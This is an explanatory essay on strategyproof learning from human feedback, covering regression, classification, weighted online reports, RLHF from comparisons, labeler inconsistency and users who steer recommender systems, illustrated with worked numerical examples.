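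The repair can nearly triple the total error. Suppose Ana labels 51 emails 0 and 50 emails 1, while Ben labels 101 emails 1. Relabeling changes all of Ana's labels to 0 and leaves Ben's at 1, so the two values tie and the tie-breaking rule picks 0. That disagrees with 151 of the original labels, whereas 1 would have disagreed with only 51. The error is never more than three times the minimum, because at least a quarter of the original labels are at or below the result and at least a quarter are at or above it. No strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a lower ratio, even for two people.

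Like the meeting rule, project-and-fit is strategyproof for constants and for lines through zero with one input. It stops being strategyproof when the line doesn't have to pass through zero. Suppose Ana labels the inputs 0 and 4 as 0 and 1, and Ben labels the inputs 1 and 2 as 1 and 0. Each person's labels lie exactly on a line, so the relabeling changes nothing. Ben can cut his average error from 0.625 to 0.5 by falsely giving his second label as 1. Dekel and colleagues cite a theorem by Border and Jordan that only dictatorships are strategyproof for a similar class of preferences. This is a serious limitation, since most labelers supply many labels and most useful models have more than one adjustable number.

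### Models with more inputs

Larger models cause less trouble if each person holds only one point. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018) proves that minimizing absolute error remains safe against groups even if the designer gives people different weights or adds a convex penalty, such as one on large coefficients. The weights may depend on the public inputs but not on the labels. Fitting a percentile other than the median is safe when the model is a single constant, but not for these larger models. In one example from the paper, fitting the 40th percentile rewards a lie.

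They also study *resistant lines*, an older statistical method. The designer splits the points into a left and a right group by their inputs and picks the line that makes the median error in each group zero. Javier Perote and Juan Perote-Peña had claimed that a broader family of such rules was strategyproof, but Chen and colleagues found counterexamples and proved the claim under stricter conditions.

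They then extend the method to d inputs by using d + 1 groups, arranged so that a flat boundary can separate any of the groups from the others. For any two different models, one then predicts higher values for everyone in at least one group. If a lie raises the predictions for a whole group, the group's median error can stay at zero only if someone whose true label was at or below the old prediction reported a higher label. That person is now worse off.

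These rules can increase squared error, which the designer may still care about. In the meeting example, least absolute error gives a total squared error of 197, which is 1.7 times the minimum of 116. Chen and colleagues proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, but the best rule they knew of had a ratio that grew with the number of people. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that the best possible guarantee is d + 1, where d is now the number of coefficients in the model. The paper achieves this by minimizing absolute error with more weight on the points where the model's predictions can change most.

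A lottery can do much better. It draws about half as many people as there are coefficients, fits their labels exactly, and uses least squares for everyone else. When the model is a single constant, this means using the average half the time and one random person's report otherwise. If Carla exaggerates by 10 minutes in a group of n people, she shifts the average by 10/n minutes, which gains her at most 5/n on average. But there is a 1/(2n) chance that the assistant draws her and follows her report, which costs her 5/n on average. The guaranteed ratio is

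2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1)

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. For ten coefficients it is 1.83, compared with 11 without the lottery. As with the earlier lottery for the thermostat, the result depends on how people feel about distance. If their discomfort grows with the square of the error, no lottery can guarantee less than d + 1. These theorems cover linear models only, so they don't say what a neural network would lose.

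Some evidence suggests that the method used to fit the data affects what people report. Huang and colleagues cite a 2015 laboratory study that found more misreporting under least squares than under a resistant line. They also mention the fashion chain Zara, where store managers often inflated their requests for scarce items, knowing that the requests fed into the company's demand forecasts.

### Yes-or-no labels

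*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) gives the example of a company that trains one spam filter on 1,000 emails that all its managers have labeled. The R&D manager considers 90% of the messages from Sales useless and may mark all of them as spam, while the Sales manager may mark none. Each manager wants the filter to agree with as many of their true labels as possible, and the company wants the fewest disagreements in total.

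Deterministic rules do badly here. Even when the company allows only three possible filters, the managers' rankings of them can vary enough for the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to apply, which leaves only dictatorships. If nine of ten managers agree and the dictator takes the opposite view on every disputed email, the filter causes nine times as many disagreements as necessary. In the worst case, this ratio grows in proportion to the number of managers. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (Balkanski and Zhu, 2024) proves that a correct prediction of the best filter can't prevent this unless the designer accepts unlimited losses when the prediction is wrong.

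The system can remove most of this loss by drawing one manager at random and using the filter that best fits that manager's labels. This is a random dictatorship, so nobody can gain by lying. In the example, this produces, on average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 times the minimum number of disagreements.

The number of labels on which two people differ behaves like a distance, so the earlier argument for random dictatorship applies. With n people who count equally, the expected ratio is at most 3 − 2/n. If some people count for more and are drawn in proportion to their weights, the bound rises to 3, but Meir and colleagues find other odds that restore 3 − 2/n. If each person's labels perfectly match some allowed filter, the bound falls to 2 − 2/n, which is the 1.8 in the example. All these bounds assume that everyone cares about the same inputs. *Tight bounds for strategyproof classification*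 shows that, in general, strategyproof rules in this setting must draw a dictator with fixed odds, and none can guarantee a ratio below 3 − 2/n.

If only two classifiers are possible, such as "yes to everything" and "no to everything", the gain from false labels can be removed even when people care about different inputs. Meir and colleagues describe a committee that decides whether teaching assistants should strike. If 60% of the economics assistants oppose the strike, their representative may claim that all of them do. The representative has no reason to lie if the committee counts each whole department for the side that most of its members favor. The ratio is then at most 3, which is the lowest limit that any truthful rule can guarantee without randomness. A lottery can lower it to 2.

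Even when the average ratio is low, a single draw can turn out badly. The company has a one in ten chance of getting a filter that nine of its ten managers dislike. That risk may be acceptable for a filter it retrains every week, but it is hard to defend for a model it trains once for millions of people.

### Labels that someone can check later

Honesty is easier to reward when the platform can check labels later, as in the mechanism for traffic reports from Hao and Duan. Each worker reports a probability r that a road is congested, and the platform trains its model on the weighted average of the reports. When it learns the outcome p, which is 1 for congestion and 0 otherwise, it updates each worker's weight:

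new weight = old weight × (1 − α(r − p)²)

Everyone starts with a weight of 1, and α is a small number that sets how fast the weights change. If a worker believes the chance of congestion is q and reports r, the expected squared error is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when r = q. With q = 0.6, an honest worker expects a squared error of 0.24, and one who reports 1 expects 0.40.

Similar formulas can reward lying. Suppose the platform gave a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and nothing to the rest. A worker who believes 0.6 would expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting honestly and 0.6 for reporting 0.8. Hedge, a standard learning method, also rewards exaggeration. It multiplies each weight by e^(−η(r − p)²), where η sets the speed of learning.

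Hao and Duan measure performance by *regret*, the platform's total squared error minus that of the best single worker in hindsight. With N workers, T rounds and a suitable α, regret is at most

3√(T ln N / 2)

For five workers and 500 rounds, this is about 60, or 0.12 per round. After 50,000 rounds, it is 0.012 per round, because total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

The median fails by this measure even if everyone is honest. It is a good compromise between people who want different things, but workers reporting on a road are estimating a fact, and most of them may be inaccurate. In one of Hao and Duan's simulations, one of five workers is off by at most 0.1, and the others by roughly 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The median would be off by about 0.6 in every round, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. Their rule gave the accurate worker more than 90% of the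 total weight within 500 rounds.

Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to judge whether radio channels were busy. Their rule corrected more of the original model's mistakes than the alternatives did, and the median came second. The reports came from radio receivers, so this is evidence that the rule identifies accurate sources, but not that it leads people to report honestly.

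The proof of honesty assumes that workers care only about their total weight over time. But their influence depends on their share of everyone's weight, which also rises when others are wrong. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) had already presented rules for experts who want influence. If those experts look only one round ahead, they report honestly and regret vanishes.

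A worker may also care about the answer itself. Someone who wants less traffic on their own street could build up weight with accurate reports and then lie about that street. With five workers and 500 rounds, α is about 0.054, so one completely false report would reduce the worker's weight by at most 5.4%, and by much less if each round contained many questions. The rule therefore discourages habitual lying more than an occasional lie about something the worker cares about.

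A system that learns from labels can't test a report of taste, such as Carla's ideal temperature, because no later event reveals the truth. Asking her afterward whether she was comfortable would only give her another chance to exaggerate. Treating the group's typical answer as the truth would reward guessing what others will say, as peer prediction does. Hao and Duan prove that under a common method that infers the truth from the reports themselves, workers can increase the weight given to their reports by siding with the majority.

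Many labels for chatbots mix fact and taste. A labeler who picks the better of two answers may be judging their accuracy, their tone or both. A developer could ask about accuracy and tone separately, giving labelers with a good record more weight on accuracy and everyone equal weight on tone. If each labeler had a single weight for both, people who are good at checking facts would also get more say over how the chatbot talks to everyone else.

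## Can training on human comparisons be made strategyproof?

Labelers in RLHF usually pick the better of two replies, so they can't directly report an exaggerated number to pull the result toward what they want. But a developer who fits a reward model to those choices converts them into numerical scores, which labelers can exaggerate through the choices they make. Hao and Duan note in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) that developers mostly average the feedback and ignore this possibility.

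### Exaggerating through comparisons

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each reply has known features and that a labeler's utility is a weighted sum of them. Suppose the features are detail and warmth. Ana cares only about detail, so her weights are (1, 0). Ben cares only about warmth, so his are (0, 1). The developer estimates both sets of weights and picks the reply with the highest total estimated utility.

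| Reply (detail, warmth) | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben | True total | Total if Ana reports (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B (3/4, 0) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

If both are honest, the model gives reply A. If Ana pretends to dislike warmth, it gives reply B, which raises her utility from 1/2 to 3/4 but lowers their total true utility from 1 to 3/4.

Ana never has to state these weights. When two replies differ only by one unit of warmth, she picks at random if she is honest. To fake a weight of −1, she picks the colder reply about 73% of the time.

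Maximizing the lowest utility among labelers doesn't make the method strategyproof. If Ben's weights were (1/2, 1/2), reply A would be worth 1/2 to both Ana and Ben, and reply B would be worth only 3/8 to Ben, so the method would pick A. Ana's lie would make A appear worthless to her, and the method would switch to B.

One labeler can eliminate almost all the welfare by misreporting their preferences. Suppose ten labelers value reply A at 0.1 each and reply B at nothing, while an eleventh gets 0.01 from B and nothing from A. B is also full of bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to care only about bullet points, B's reported total can exceed A's, and choosing B lowers the true total from 1 to 0.01. More data doesn't prevent this, because the developer would only learn the false weights more precisely.

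### Why complete honesty can cost so much

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest possible welfare, however much data it has. For ten labelers, that is 10%. For methods that don't use chance, the proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem:

1. Give every reply a feature of its own, so that labelers' weights can express any ranking.
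2. Let each labeler value their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing.
3. By the theorem, a strategyproof method either follows one fixed labeler or only ever picks between two replies.
4. Suppose it follows Ana, who ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. It picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth nearly 10.
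5. Suppose instead that it only ever picks between two replies. If everyone's top two are other replies, it achieves almost nothing.

The paper extends this to lotteries by treating every strategyproof lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and choices between fixed pairs. This seems to leave out some rules that Gibbard's theorem allows, such as drawing a labeler at random and picking at random from that labeler's top two. In the paper's test case, everyone has a different favorite and the same second choice, so this rule achieves about half of the best total. The bound can probably still be proved with a harder test case, in which everyone has a hundred near-favorites and only the least liked of these is shared. A strategyproof lottery will then rarely pick the shared one, and any other pick pleases at most one person.

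If no reply has negative value to anyone, choosing a randomly drawn labeler's favorite reply achieves at least 1/k of the best total, because each of the k labelers gets their favorite with probability 1/k. Choosing one of the m possible replies at random achieves at least 1/m. The bound of 1/k can therefore hold only if there are at least as many possible replies as labelers, which is almost always true of text.

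### Taking the median of the labelers

The 1/k bound relies on labelers being able to hold any preferences over the model's possible behaviors. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by restricting those behaviors. Their *hyperrectangle assumption* is that the average feature values a model can reach form a box, so the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Replies A and B violate it, since B gains detail only by giving up warmth. When it holds, they propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs:

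1. For each labeler separately, find the weights that make that person's labels most likely. This is the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labels.
3. Take one set of weights from each region and compute the median for each feature. Doing this for every combination gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by the lowest welfare it achieves under any of these medians, and choose the model with the highest score.

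Suppose first that the labels reveal everyone's weights exactly, and that detail and warmth can each be set anywhere from −1 to 1.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | −0.2 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 2 |
| Carla | −3 | 0.1 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Sum | −1.5 | 1.9 |

Both medians are positive, so the method sets both features to 1. Only the sign of each median matters, which makes the method a majority vote on each feature. Carla could claim a weight of −300 on detail without changing the result. But because the method ignores how much she dislikes detail, the total utility is only 0.4, whereas low detail and high warmth would have given 3.4.

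Real labels are noisy, which leaves a small reason to exaggerate. Carla's weight on warmth is only 0.1, so if two replies differ by one unit of warmth, she honestly picks the warmer one 52.5% of the time. With 100 such labels, there is about a 27% chance that fewer than half favor warmth, which would give her estimated weight the wrong sign. If she labels as though her weight were 2, this error becomes extremely unlikely.

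With n comparisons per labeler and d features, the most that labeler i can gain by misreporting is, with probability at least 1 − δ,

C κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where C is a constant. Four times as many comparisons roughly halve this limit. The number κᵢ measures *data coverage*, or how well the pairs shown to a labeler can reveal their weights on everything a model might do. It is lower when coverage is better. If the replies in each pair differ by one unit in detail and, independently, by one unit in warmth, κᵢ is about 1.4. If they differ by only 0.1 in warmth, it rises to about 10, and the same guarantee takes about 50 times as many comparisons. Labelers can't influence κᵢ, because it depends on the pairs and not on their answers.

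The second guarantee limits the loss of average welfare compared with the best model. If labelers are honest, it is at most

C √(d log(k/δ)/k) + C k √((d + log(k/δ))/n) κ*

where κ* measures coverage of the best model only. The gain from lying depends on coverage of every model, since a lie might lead to any of them. The same limit on the loss applies if labelers use any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign.

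The second term, which comes from estimation errors, grows with the number of labelers. If a project goes from 10 labelers to 100, each labeler has to make about 100 times as many comparisons to keep this term steady. The paper gives no experiments and no value for C, which makes the number of comparisons a real project would need hard to estimate.

The first term is the gap between the median and the average labeler. Adding labelers shrinks it only if the two are equal in the wider population, as they are when opinion is symmetric. If two thirds of people give warmth a weight of 1 and one third give it −4, the median stays at 1 and the average at −0.67 however many labelers take part. The box is also a strong assumption for text, where more detail usually means less brevity. The method looks most promising for a few independent settings on which opinion is roughly symmetric.

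### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, avoid the box assumption by holding votes on queries instead of features. A query here is a choice between two replies, and α is the difference between their features. A model with weights θ picks the first reply with probability p = e^(α·θ)/(1 + e^(α·θ)). Its *impact vector* is

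ψ = average over queries of (p − 1/2) α

A person with weights w gets w·ψ more utility from this model than from coin flips.

If the only query is whether to give reply B or reply A from the first example, the difference α is (1/4, −1/2). A model that always picks B has an impact of (1/8, −1/4), which is worth 1/8 to Ana and −1/4 to Ben. Always picking A reverses both signs.

A developer can have labelers vote on the replies to each query. This is strategyproof under any voting rule in which an extra vote for a reply never makes it less likely to win and a unanimous choice always wins. A labeler's welfare is a sum over queries, and a false vote on a query can only worsen that query's result for the labeler. Labelers can't gain by exaggerating because a vote records only which reply they prefer.

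One such rule makes the model pick each reply as often as labelers prefer it, which is equivalent to a random dictatorship. The developer could train a separate model for every labeler and draw one at random for each query, but a single model is enough. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the possible impacts form a convex shape, and that every impact inside it comes from exactly one set of weights, ignoring weights that affect none of the queries. The developer can therefore average the labelers' ideal impacts and find the one model that gives everyone the same expected utility as the random draw. If 70% of labelers prefer B in the example, this model has α·θ = 0.85 and picks B 70% of the time. If everyone prefers B, θ would have to be infinite, so a real model can only come close to always picking B.

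A random dictatorship follows one labeler chosen at random and ignores the strength of preferences, so it can choose badly. Suppose one labeler prefers reply X to reply Y by 12 units, and nine others prefer Y by 1 unit each. Always picking X would beat coin flips by 1.5 units in total. The random dictatorship picks Y 90% of the time and does 1.2 units worse than coin flips. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship's share of the best possible gain over coin flips can be arbitrarily small.

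This is consistent with the earlier 1/k guarantee, which measures utility from zero instead of from coin flips. If X is worth 12 to the one labeler, Y is worth 1 to each of the others, and nothing else has value, the random dictatorship achieves 9.3 out of 12, or 78%.

### Losses on four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from four sets of real comparisons to see how large the loss might be in practice. The largest loss was on trolley problems, which ask whom a vehicle should spare. Another set, the chatbot comparisons, came from 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment dataset.

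| Comparisons | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot replies | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the gap between the shares of people who prefer each option, so 0.60 means an 80–20 split. The loss, again measured relative to coin flips, was larger where people disagreed more. It was never close to total, because strong minorities faced weak majorities too rarely. But some chatbot annotators still ended up worse off than with coin flips, as some did under ordinary RLHF and under the model with the highest total welfare.

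These figures are rough because they depend on estimated weights. On comparisons left out of the estimation, the weights predicted 74.5% of chatbot choices but only 60.1% of choices in the trolley problems, where guessing would get 50%. The study didn't test whether anyone would mislabel on purpose.

A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof, and might lose less. If 80% of people prefer one reply and everyone cares equally, majority rule achieves all of the possible gain over a coin flip, while random dictatorship achieves 60% of it. But a group in the minority on every query would never get its way.

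### Why two papers seem to disagree about RLHF

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, is strategyproof in the limit where labels contain no noise. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that RLHF methods can reward lying, but their result describes a different procedure.

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the method combines | Each labeler's estimated weights | Labels on each query |
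| Label noise | Present, so labels reveal how strongly people feel | None in the limit, so labels reveal only which reply people prefer |
| Queries | Training pairs can differ from later use | Same mix in training and later use |
| Outcome | The model with the highest estimated welfare | A model whose choices reproduce the votes on average |

In the first example, Ana gains because her false dislike of warmth lowers A's total. If the developer counts noise-free votes on A against B, the same lie has no effect because Ana already votes for B.

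With noisy labels, pooled RLHF is no longer strategyproof, even under the other conditions of Wojtowicz and colleagues. If Ana prefers a reply by one unit and labels honestly, she picks it 73% of the time. If she labels as if she preferred it by three units, she picks it 95% of the time. When she is one of ten equal labelers, this exaggeration raises the model's probability of choosing that reply by 2.2 percentage points. Exaggerating more always gains her a little more. This is a mild form of lying, since at the extreme Ana picks the reply she truly prefers every time. If everyone did so, pooled RLHF would become a random dictatorship and lose all information about how strongly people feel.

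Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that training on pooled comparisons ranks replies by *Borda count*, which adds up how often each reply beats the others. They warned that this gives annotators a reason to misreport. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the proof. In the proof, training adjusts the rewards until each reply's total predicted wins match its actual wins, and a reply with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the two rankings match. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this requires each reply to have its own reward, and that the ranking also depends on which replies the developer chooses to compare.

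Suppose Ana ranks four replies A, B, C, D, while Ben and Carla both rank them B, A, C, D. They compare every pair equally often and with almost no noise.

| Wins against other replies | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Ana marks C and D as better than B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

According to *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), RLHF that simply maximizes the learned reward always picks the reply with the highest Borda count. Ana's false labels therefore change the result from B to A, her favorite.

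The lie works because the finished model never has to choose between B and D. If the model later faced the same pairs the labelers saw and reproduced their votes, Ana's lie would make it pick D over B more often, which she wouldn't want. Suppose she values the four replies at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her votes would then affect her welfare in proportion to the sum of each reply's value times the number of replies she marks it above. That sum is 14 if she is honest and 11 if she lies.

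The two papers are therefore compatible. In this example, the impact vector is the Borda count measured from its midpoint and rescaled. Voters do best by being honest if the model reproduces the votes behind those counts, but lying can help them if the developer uses the counts to select a single winner. Standard RLHF trains a model to produce responses with high rewards, so chatbots are probably closer to the second case.

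Both papers also assume that utility is linear in fixed features. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become approximate if training also changes the features, as it does when a developer trains a whole neural network. The developer could instead use a computer to search for lies that benefit the person telling them, and adjust the method until the search finds none. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reports that in auctions designed this way, the search can miss lies that a stronger search would find.

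### Labelers with no settled preference

All these methods assume that labelers have preferences to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts unreliable answers by cause and argues that developers should check this assumption before asking how to combine the answers. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person rated the same greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

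Such answers are common enough to matter. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. Less consistent annotators also rated prompts as less harmful on average, so the errors don't simply cancel out. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

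The objection is a good reason to test labelers' consistency, but these tests don't make strategyproofness unnecessary. Filtering for consistency can even increase the share of strategic labelers, because it can remove honest people who are inconsistent while keeping those who give the same false answer every time, like Carla with her 30 degrees. If 10 of 100 labelers are strategic and the filter removes 30 honest ones, the strategic share rises from 10% to about 14%.

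What counts as an honest label also depends on the labeler's job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between labelers who extend the designers' own judgment, those who provide evidence about something such as community standards, and those who have the authority to decide how the model should behave. A developer can check the first group's labels by labeling a sample itself, and can check the second's claims about community standards against a survey. Strategyproof training matters most for labelers with authority, because nobody else can tell which of their answers are false.

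## Do people change their behavior to steer systems that learn from it?

Labelers know their answers will train a model. People who skip a song or close a chat often know that a system is learning from them too, and some change their behavior to steer it. If Ana skips a song she likes because she doesn't want ten more like it, the system records a dislike.

A *naive* user does whatever they enjoy most at the moment, while a *strategic* user also considers what the system will infer. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, express this as two policies. Let Zₜ be the recommendation in round t, Bₜ the user's response and U the user's enjoyment:

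naive: in each round, choose Bₜ to maximize U(Bₜ, Zₜ)

strategic: choose a policy to maximize E[U(B₁, Z₁) + … + U(B_T, Z_T)]

The strategic user chooses based on how they think the system turns responses into recommendations. With only one round, the two policies are the same.

Suppose a music player picks two songs for Ana, and the first is a novelty song worth 1 to her. If she listens, the player picks another novelty song, worth only 0.2. If she skips it, the player goes back to jazz, worth 1.5. A naive Ana listens because she enjoys the first song, but a strategic Ana skips it because skipping gives her 1.5 in total and listening gives her only 1.2. Like the person making paperclips, the strategic Ana gives up something now to get a better result later. But this player is designed for naive users, so it wrongly treats her skip as evidence that she dislikes the first song.

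### An experiment with a music player

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people to test whether users change their behavior to steer a system that learns from it, and analyzed data from 657 after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behavior. Participants used a custom music player in two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, so only the instructions differed between groups.

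The *incentive condition* varied what participants expected to gain. The researchers told half of them that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the general population's tastes. The *information condition* came before the second session. One group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, another read the same about listening time, and a third got no new information.

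| Average change per person | Likes and dislikes | Skips within 5 seconds | Other clicks on the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting recommendations, compared with not | +3.6 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Told that likes matter, compared with no information | +2.9 | Not significant | Not significant |
| Told that listening time matters, compared with no information | −3.0 | Not significant | Not significant |

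People who read that likes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those who read that listening time mattered rated 6.4. The ratio is 1.8, although the paper's abstract gives 1.9. People who expected recommendations also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song, apparently to get through more of them.

Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the results came from participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. The promise of recommendations increased clicks that the instructions never mentioned. Telling people about listening time reduced their likes, which those instructions didn't mention either. And the promise affected age groups differently, adding 5.6 quick skips among younger participants but only 1.3 among those over 35.

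These arguments are convincing for the incentive condition but less so for the information condition. If people were using likes to get better recommendations, learning that likes mattered should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations. The study found no clear sign that it did, so some participants may just have followed the hint. The experiment also counted ratings without testing whether they were honest, and people can steer the system without misreporting by giving honest ratings to more songs.

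In the survey afterward, one participant said they hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed, kept several accounts or used private browsing. About 47% described steering the platforms they normally use, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

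*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) also found that about 60 of 100 surveyed TikTok users took steps to shape their feeds. In a survey of 100 people, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) found that 68 had interacted with content to influence their own recommendations and 62 had avoided interacting for the same reason. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) had predicted that strategic behavior by users would be limited and mostly cooperative. It now looks common, although much of it does seem cooperative.

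### From songs to assistants

The music study shows that telling people in one sentence how a system learns can change what they do, even when little is at stake. It can't show how far they would go to influence something important, or what they would do if they had to work out how the system learns themselves. Unlike a music player, an assistant is also something people can talk to, so Ana could just say that she likes the novelty song but doesn't want more songs like it.

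Some of the best evidence on how people behave when training an AI comes from Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with neither getting anything if it is rejected. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to a summary by the researchers' university, WashU. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, even when this cost them money. They continued to do so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything, so part of the change had apparently become a habit. A system that learned from these later choices would be learning from behavior that the earlier training had changed.

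Evidence about chatbots with memory is thinner. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) notes that ChatGPT may save details about people without being asked. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions described closing, redirecting or restarting conversations. The paper treats these actions as clues to what users expect the companion to remember. One user wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and others wanted to edit or delete what it had stored. The interviews don't measure how common these actions are, and a person who restarts a chat isn't necessarily trying to mislead the assistant.

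### Wanting approval or wanting accuracy

Much of the theory of strategic users grew out of *strategic classification*, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues formalized in 2016. A designer announces a rule for classifying people, who then spend effort or money changing their features to get a better result.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 600. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $2 without making the applicant more likely to repay. If the cutoff is 600, everyone with a true score of at least 550 will find it worth reaching. If the bank raises the cutoff to 650, only people with a true score of at least 600 will. The bank then lends to the people it wanted to, but those between 600 and 650 have to pay to look better than they are.

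Loan applicants want approval whether or not they deserve it, while people using a music player usually want it to learn their tastes, at least well enough to play what they like. Haupt and colleagues show that steering can do harm even when the system's objective exactly matches what its users want.

In their model, a new user first samples various kinds of content, and the system then decides what to recommend. Suppose a majority and a minority each have their own favorite content, and both also like mainstream videos. A minority user who watches a mainstream video, and happens to watch nothing typical of the minority, looks like a member of the majority. If watching mainstream videos is worth 0.3 to her now but adds a 20% risk of losing recommendations worth 1.8 later, the expected loss of 0.36 is larger than the gain, so she avoids them even though she likes them.

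Haupt and colleagues also find that minority users watch videos typical of their group even when they dislike the videos. This finding doesn't quite follow in their main example, where the system already recognizes anyone who avoids all mainstream videos as a minority user. It would follow if the system assumed that people who watched nothing belonged to the majority.

Exaggeration also harms other members of the group. If minority users exaggerate their behavior, the system learns to associate the group with that exaggerated behavior, and a member who behaves naturally is harder to recognize. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member of a group that exaggerates would do at least as well if none of them did.

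### What steering costs an impulsive user

Steering is harder for people who spend the most time on things that do them little good. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a system that optimizes for engagement and a person whose deliberate side decides whether to engage with a recommendation and whose impulsive side decides for how long.

Suppose Ana wants calm music while she works. Each calm recommendation is worth 1 to her. Her favorite singer distracts her and is worth only 0.8, but keeps her listening twice as long. Many other users want the singer, so the system starts with that. If Ana refuses, she gets nothing this time and calm music from then on. Let γ be the weight she gives each recommendation relative to the one before. Always accepting the singer is worth 0.8/(1 − γ), while refusing once is worth γ/(1 − γ), so refusing pays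 only if γ is above 0.8. In general, her effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), must be longer than

r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the value of each recommendation. The threshold here is 5 recommendations. If the singer were worth 0.95, it would be 20. Someone who looks less far ahead keeps accepting the singer, and the system learns to keep offering it.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If each press lowers Ana's utility by 0.1, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5, because she can signal her disinterest and still listen about half the time. Shirali applies the same model to chatbots that earn more from long conversations, where an engineer who wants a quick answer faces the same problem as Ana. The model assumes that users know what is good for them and that the system has access to their strategies, so real users may need more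 patience than the model predicts.

### When should a designer discourage steering?

When Ana skips the novelty song, she corrects a poor inference and nobody else loses. When Carla turns a shared thermostat to 30 so that the assistant will overestimate her ideal temperature, she takes influence away from Ana and Ben. A useful way to distinguish these cases is to ask whether the person would still want to mislead a system that already knew everyone's preferences. Carla would, but Ana would have no reason to. Steering like Ana's points to a fault in the system, and a designer who only suppressed it would leave her with worse music.

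Steering other people's feeds can be helpful or harmful. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 people had tried it, for example to promote small creators or limit the spread of posts they considered harmful. The paper models a recommender that keeps only the strongest patterns in its data and can therefore miss a minority's tastes completely. If enough mainstream users deliberately engage with a niche item, the recommender keeps that pattern too, and minority users get better recommendations. In a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, this improved recommendations for the targeted niche readers and barely changed overall accuracy. But bots and organized groups can use the same method to bury a book, so a designer can't judge such a campaign by its method alone.

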